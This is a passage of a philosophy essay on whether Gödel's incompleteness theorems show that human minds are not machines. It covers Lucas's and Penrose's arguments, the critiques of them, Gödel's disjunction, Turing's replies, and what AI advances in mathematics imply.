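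"Understanding" is more ambiguous. In one ordinary sense, it means being able to pass the tests teachers use to check whether a pupil has understood. Language models understand many things in this sense, though unevenly. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) suggests that they may understand language "in their own ways", but also says that their creators know less and less about how this is possible. Searle, as Loginov and colleagues explain, was concerned instead with a conscious grasp of meaning, which is why he asked readers to imagine being the man in the room. A person can tell by introspection whether Chinese sentences mean anything to them, but nobody can introspect for the whole system, so the thought experiment can't settle whether anything besides the man has that conscious grasp.

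We can't tell directly from a model's abilities, or from the patterns inside it, whether it is conscious. Turing accepted that there is something mysterious about consciousness, but he didn't think people had to solve the mystery before answering his question about the imitation game. That is reasonable if the question is about intelligence, but conversation is weaker evidence of experience in a language model than in a person. Children cry when they hurt themselves long before they can read what others have written about pain. A language model learns from an enormous amount of such writing, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it had ever felt any.

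## Whether the limits of formal systems separate people from computers

Searle's argument concerned something a computer might lack no matter what it could do. Another argument is meant to prove mathematically that there is a particular task people can do and computers can't. If a machine prints statements of arithmetic, those statements and everything that follows from them are the theorems of some formal system. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system of a certain strength leaves out some truths of arithmetic. If people can see the truths that a machine's system leaves out, perhaps people are not machines.

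### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem applies to any formal system F that meets three conditions:

- A Turing machine can check whether something is a proof in F.
- F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- F contains basic arithmetic, with addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

For every such F, there is a statement of arithmetic that F neither proves nor refutes. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption by choosing a different statement.

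The theorem requires every one of these conditions. A system with every truth of arithmetic as an axiom leaves nothing undecided, but no machine can check its proofs. An inconsistent system proves every statement. Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms, but it can't express the arithmetic of whole numbers.

Gödel numbered formulas and proofs, much as Turing later numbered machine tables, so that statements about numbers could also describe proofs. He then constructed a statement G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. The main part of the argument is short:

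1. Suppose F proves G. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so F can also prove that this proof of G exists.
2. But "a proof of G exists" amounts to "not G". F has now proved both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
3. Therefore, if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G. And since G is true exactly when F doesn't prove it, G is true.

If F includes a little more arithmetic, it can formalize this reasoning and prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

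### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of types of operation and built-in assumptions. One can write them down as rules and axioms.
2. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of a formal system F.
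3. A machine that models a human mind must be consistent and capable of simple arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a statement G that the machine can't produce as true.
5. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that G is true.
6. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

Lucas accepted that machines might do better than people at nearly everything else. He compared the argument to a game in which a *mechanist*, someone who believes that the mind is a machine, moves first by naming a machine. Lucas then finds that machine's G. The mechanist may add G to the machine as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a G of its own. The mechanist may instead add a rule that supplies an endless series of such statements, but the rule is itself finite, so the machine that uses it also has a further G.

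The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can prove that as well. To do better than the machine, the person has to know that F is consistent.

### Whether people can know that the system is consistent

Most mathematicians are confident that a familiar system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, is consistent, but such confidence can be misplaced. Gottlob Frege's axioms for sets and numbers looked like plain logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them. And the system that matters here includes everything a person can prove, not just the axioms of school arithmetic.

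Lucas replied that people are fallible but not inconsistent in the way a formal system can be. An inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas people who notice a contradiction in their beliefs try to remove it. This is a good reason to think that people aren't hopelessly inconsistent reasoners, but it doesn't show that a system containing all their methods of proof has no hidden contradiction.

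He also pointed out that people can step outside a system to judge it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a principle that goes beyond it. But *Shadows of the Mind*, in the London Review of Books, observes that this shows only that someone who follows Gentzen's proof isn't confined to ordinary arithmetic. That person may still be using another formal system.

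In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he read to a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) shifted the burden to the mechanist by asking whether the proposed machine would ever affirm its own Gödel sentence, G. If it would, the machine is inconsistent and is not a model of a mind. If it would not, there is something the machine can't prove, so it must be consistent, and Lucas can conclude that G is true.

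Lucas now relies on information that somebody gave him. If the mechanist gave the machine the same information, it could also conclude that G is true, since it can already prove that G follows from its consistency. Lucas might object that the extra information makes it a different machine, but then learning that information has changed Lucas too.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes a sentence, devised by C. H. Whiteley in 1962, that applies the same kind of argument to Lucas himself: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and assert it. Nobody would conclude that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks. The sentence isn't a statement of arithmetic, so the parallel with G is imperfect, but it does show that when one thinker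 can assert a truth and another can't, this need not reveal any deep difference between them.

### Which system a person would be

Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that if people are machines, and F is the system that captures what they can prove, they might never work out what F is. A person has to understand a system very well to construct its G, and a system that described all human mathematical ability could be too complicated for anyone to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might help with a long calculation, but if F includes everything the whole mathematical community can prove, the community might not be able to see that F is consistent either.

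Chalmers (1995) makes the same difficulty more precise in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. Scientists might discover F by studying brains, but they would be using observations as well as the methods of proof in F. A machine with the same observations might also discover which system it was. To get a contradiction, people would have to recognise by reasoning alone that F is their own system and that it is consistent, but nobody can tell by introspection which program their brain is running, if it is running one.

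The physicist Roger Penrose thought that people could inspect F and recognise that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. If F contains our own methods, its axioms should seem true to us and its rules should seem valid. Chalmers answers that a program simulating a brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can convert it into one, but a single rule in that list might be as complicated as the brain. People could use such a rule reliably without being able to see that it is valid, just as they recognise faces without knowing how.

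### Penrose's argument of 1994

Penrose tried to avoid these objections in his book *Shadows of the Mind*. His new argument doesn't require anyone to discover which system they are. It asks what would follow if someone *were* a given system. In the version that Penrose (1996) gives in a reply to critics, "I am F" is short for "F contains all the methods of mathematical proof that are humanly accessible". The argument then runs:

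1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On our supposition the axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this statement is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. Those are exactly what F′ contains, so F′ should be able to prove it.
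5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

Chalmers thought this argument much better than the earlier ones, because it has none of their obvious flaws. He thought the problem was its assumption that we know our own methods are sound, which leads to a contradiction even if the mind is not a machine. Let S be the sentence "I will never accept S as beyond doubt." If I accepted S, I would know that I had accepted it, so I would have to accept that S is false. Someone who is certain that their beliefs are consistent can therefore work out that they will never accept S. But that is what S states, so in reaching this conclusion they have accepted S, which contradicts it.

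Penrose replied that his argument needs only statements that a particular Turing machine never halts. S isn't one of them. He describes an imaginary being that announces all and only the true statements of this kind, and that can privately believe in its own reliability without contradiction. He is right that such a being is possible. But the argument also uses the statement "I am F" and the claim that everything F proves is true, and neither is about whether a machine halts.

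Later logicians tried to make Penrose's argument exact and ran into problems. According to Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, the argument seems to need concepts of truth and knowability that apply without restriction, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on these concepts either block Penrose's reasoning or require further assumptions. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. Penrose's conclusion could still be true, but this argument for it raises difficulties similar to the paradox of "This sentence is false".

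### The idealised mathematician

People die, lose interest and make mistakes. Everything that any person ever proves fits on a finite list, which a machine could print. Lucas answered that the test is what a living person *could* go on to do, not what they have done by the time they die. This is fair, since we also judge a calculator by how it would handle sums that nobody has typed into it.

Penrose likewise set aside errors such as the one in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. He argued that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so we should compare machines with an ideal of what human understanding can achieve in principle. He admitted that actual mathematicians might be computational even if this ideal is not, but he thought it would then be hard to explain how they get as close to it as they do.

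It is difficult to choose which idealised person to compare with machines. If the ideal is a person with unlimited time and paper who never makes mistakes, nothing obvious prevents the statements that person can prove from being the theorems of one very complicated formal system. If it is a person who recognises every consistent system as consistent, that person surpasses every machine, but only because the description includes the ability in dispute. *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (Kashtan, 2020) quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro's 1998 conclusion that no plausible mechanist thesis is "sufficiently precise to be undermined by the incompleteness theorems". Kashtan remarks that this is little comfort to mechanists, who want their thesis to be true and not just too vague to refute.

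### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion. In a lecture of 1951, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve by any proof. The reasoning, as Sieg and Koellner explain it, comes to this:

1. Suppose that some Turing machine can list every statement of mathematics that people could ever prove.
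2. The statements on the list are then the theorems of a formal system F. If people can prove only truths, F is consistent.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, F doesn't prove that it is consistent. So people can't prove this either, although it is true.
4. They can't refute it, because it is true. It is therefore a problem that no human proof can ever settle.

Gödel expressed such problems as questions about equations in whole numbers. He called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner agrees, at least given precisely stated assumptions about truth and provability.

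Gödel believed the first alternative. Like Hilbert, he was convinced that people can in principle solve every well-posed problem of mathematics, and if so, no machine can match them. But he didn't claim to have proved it. He could not rule out that some theorem-proving machine equals human mathematical intuition, or even that people might discover one by experiment, though they could never prove it sound. He told Hao Wang that a proof that the mind is not a machine would have to wait until somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

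Koellner describes a formal framework that seems to include every assumption Lucas and the earlier Penrose made. The disjunction can be proved in this framework, but results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that its first alternative cannot. Anyone who wants to prove that alternative may therefore need a new premise about the mind. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner finds that Penrose's 1994 argument goes beyond the framework, because it needs concepts of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability.

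The first alternative shows that the mind is more than the brain only if the brain is a finite machine of the kind Turing described. Gödel accepted that premise and drew the conclusion. Someone who shares his view of mathematics could instead reject the premise, as Penrose does. The incompleteness theorem is Penrose's main reason for expecting uncomputable physics in the brain.

### Turing's reply

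Turing discussed the "mathematical objection" to thinking machines more than ten years before Lucas published it. In his 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine might show if it is not expected to be infallible. Mathematicians make mistakes while looking for new methods, and he thought it only fair to let machines make them too.

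In 1950 Turing added that people have no reason to feel superior when a machine fails on a question constructed specially for it. They have scored a "petty triumph" over one machine, and another might answer the question. Lucas replied that he was claiming only a difference, not superiority, and that a single failure is enough to show a difference. His reply answers the remark about triumph but not the point about mistakes.

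A simple program shows how much difference allowing mistakes can make. For every Turing machine started on a blank tape, its initial answer is that the machine never halts. It then runs all the machines, a few steps each in turn, and changes its answer for any machine that halts. It makes infinitely many mistakes but eventually corrects each one, so its final answer for every machine is right.

One of the machines searches through the theorems of ordinary arithmetic and halts if it finds a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, the program will forever output that this machine never halts, which amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. The program does the same for every other consistent formal system. No formal system has exactly the program's final answers as its theorems, because no machine can list all the Turing machines that never halt. The program doesn't produce such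 a list, since it never indicates which of its answers are final.

Lucas considered a similar machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that accepts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas answered that it would still follow definite rules, so one could construct a Gödel statement for it. But in a footnote to this reply, he requires that a machine be able to list the statements it accepts. A machine can list everything our program *ever* asserts, but that list contains contradictions, so Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to the assertions the program never withdraws, because no machine can list them.

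The program is not intelligent. It lists the consistency of arithmetic as true only because nothing has yet refuted that guess, whereas a mathematician has reasons to believe it. But Lucas's argument was supposed to identify something that no machine can produce as true, and a machine that can retract earlier outputs can produce any of these statements. Lucas would have to say that the machine doesn't *know* they are true. That may be so, but his argument would then depend on what knowledge is, which Gödel's theorem doesn't address.

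Turing also thought that an intelligent machine would need contact with others. In his 1948 report he wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". He thought people spend about twenty years absorbing techniques from others before they perhaps make a few discoveries, and he regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community. A machine that takes part in this search will acquire methods its designers never gave it, so its initial axioms are a poor guide to what it will eventually assert. One could still treat the machine and everything it will ever be told as one larger system, but one could do the same with a mathematician.

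### What a computer calculates and what it asserts

A language model calculates by fixed rules, and each multiplication is as accurate as the hardware allows. But the sentences it prints need not be theorems of arithmetic. It can print "9 is a prime number", which is false, and "the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent", which those axioms can't prove if they are consistent. The rules determine which words the model prints, but they don't guarantee that the words form a true statement or one that follows from a particular set of axioms.

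Lucas knew of this objection from Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and others. He replied that a computer's basic operations completely determine its output, so if the output includes arithmetic, Gödel's theorem applies to it directly. He was right that describing a computer at a higher level doesn't free it from its program. If everything a model would ever assert were consistent and included enough arithmetic, there would be a true statement that it never asserted. But the theorem would then apply to a system that describes the model's entire behaviour, not to the textbook system the model happens to be discussing. People would find it as hard to tell whether that system was consistent as to tell whether their own was.

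### AI and new mathematics

In 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI systems solved other problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. It is no longer reasonable to claim that machines cannot find important new proofs. Sieg's 2006 judgement that Turing was "unreasonably optimistic" about how well machines would do at mathematics is now out of date.

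Gödel's theorem limits which statements have proofs in a formal system. It has no bearing on how hard it is to find the proofs that exist, so it never implied that machines couldn't find difficult ones. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, lies within a single formal system, so exhaustive search would have reached it eventually, although not in the lifetime of the universe. Lucas himself expected machines to outdo people in most of arithmetic.

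Penrose claimed more than Lucas did. He wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could produce the kind of easy, intelligent-sounding dialogue he had invented for a robot mathematician. Conversational AI systems now discuss mathematics fluently, including Gödel's theorem. He also thought it very unlikely that either natural selection or AI research could produce an algorithm equal to human mathematical understanding, since our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory. That argument is less persuasive now that language models have gained mathematical abilities through training, without anyone programming them in. But these abilities don't refute Penrose's main claim, because he was comparing computers with everything human understanding could achieve in principle.

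These successes also don't show that the human mind is a machine. Two very different processes can lead to the same theorem, and a proof inside one formal system can't show whether its author could go beyond every such system. It would be more relevant if AI systems proposed new axioms that mathematicians accepted for good reasons, as Gödel hoped people would do with axioms of infinity. That would be strong evidence against the idea that only people can extend mathematics this way, but it wouldn't establish which half of Gödel's disjunction is true.

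Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex artificial system might develop a mind of its own and answer Gödel's questions correctly. But he said that it would then no longer count as a machine, because nobody could explain what it did by the operations of its parts. This reply does not apply to a digital computer, because a person with enough time and paper could work through every step that led to its output, however surprising the output was.
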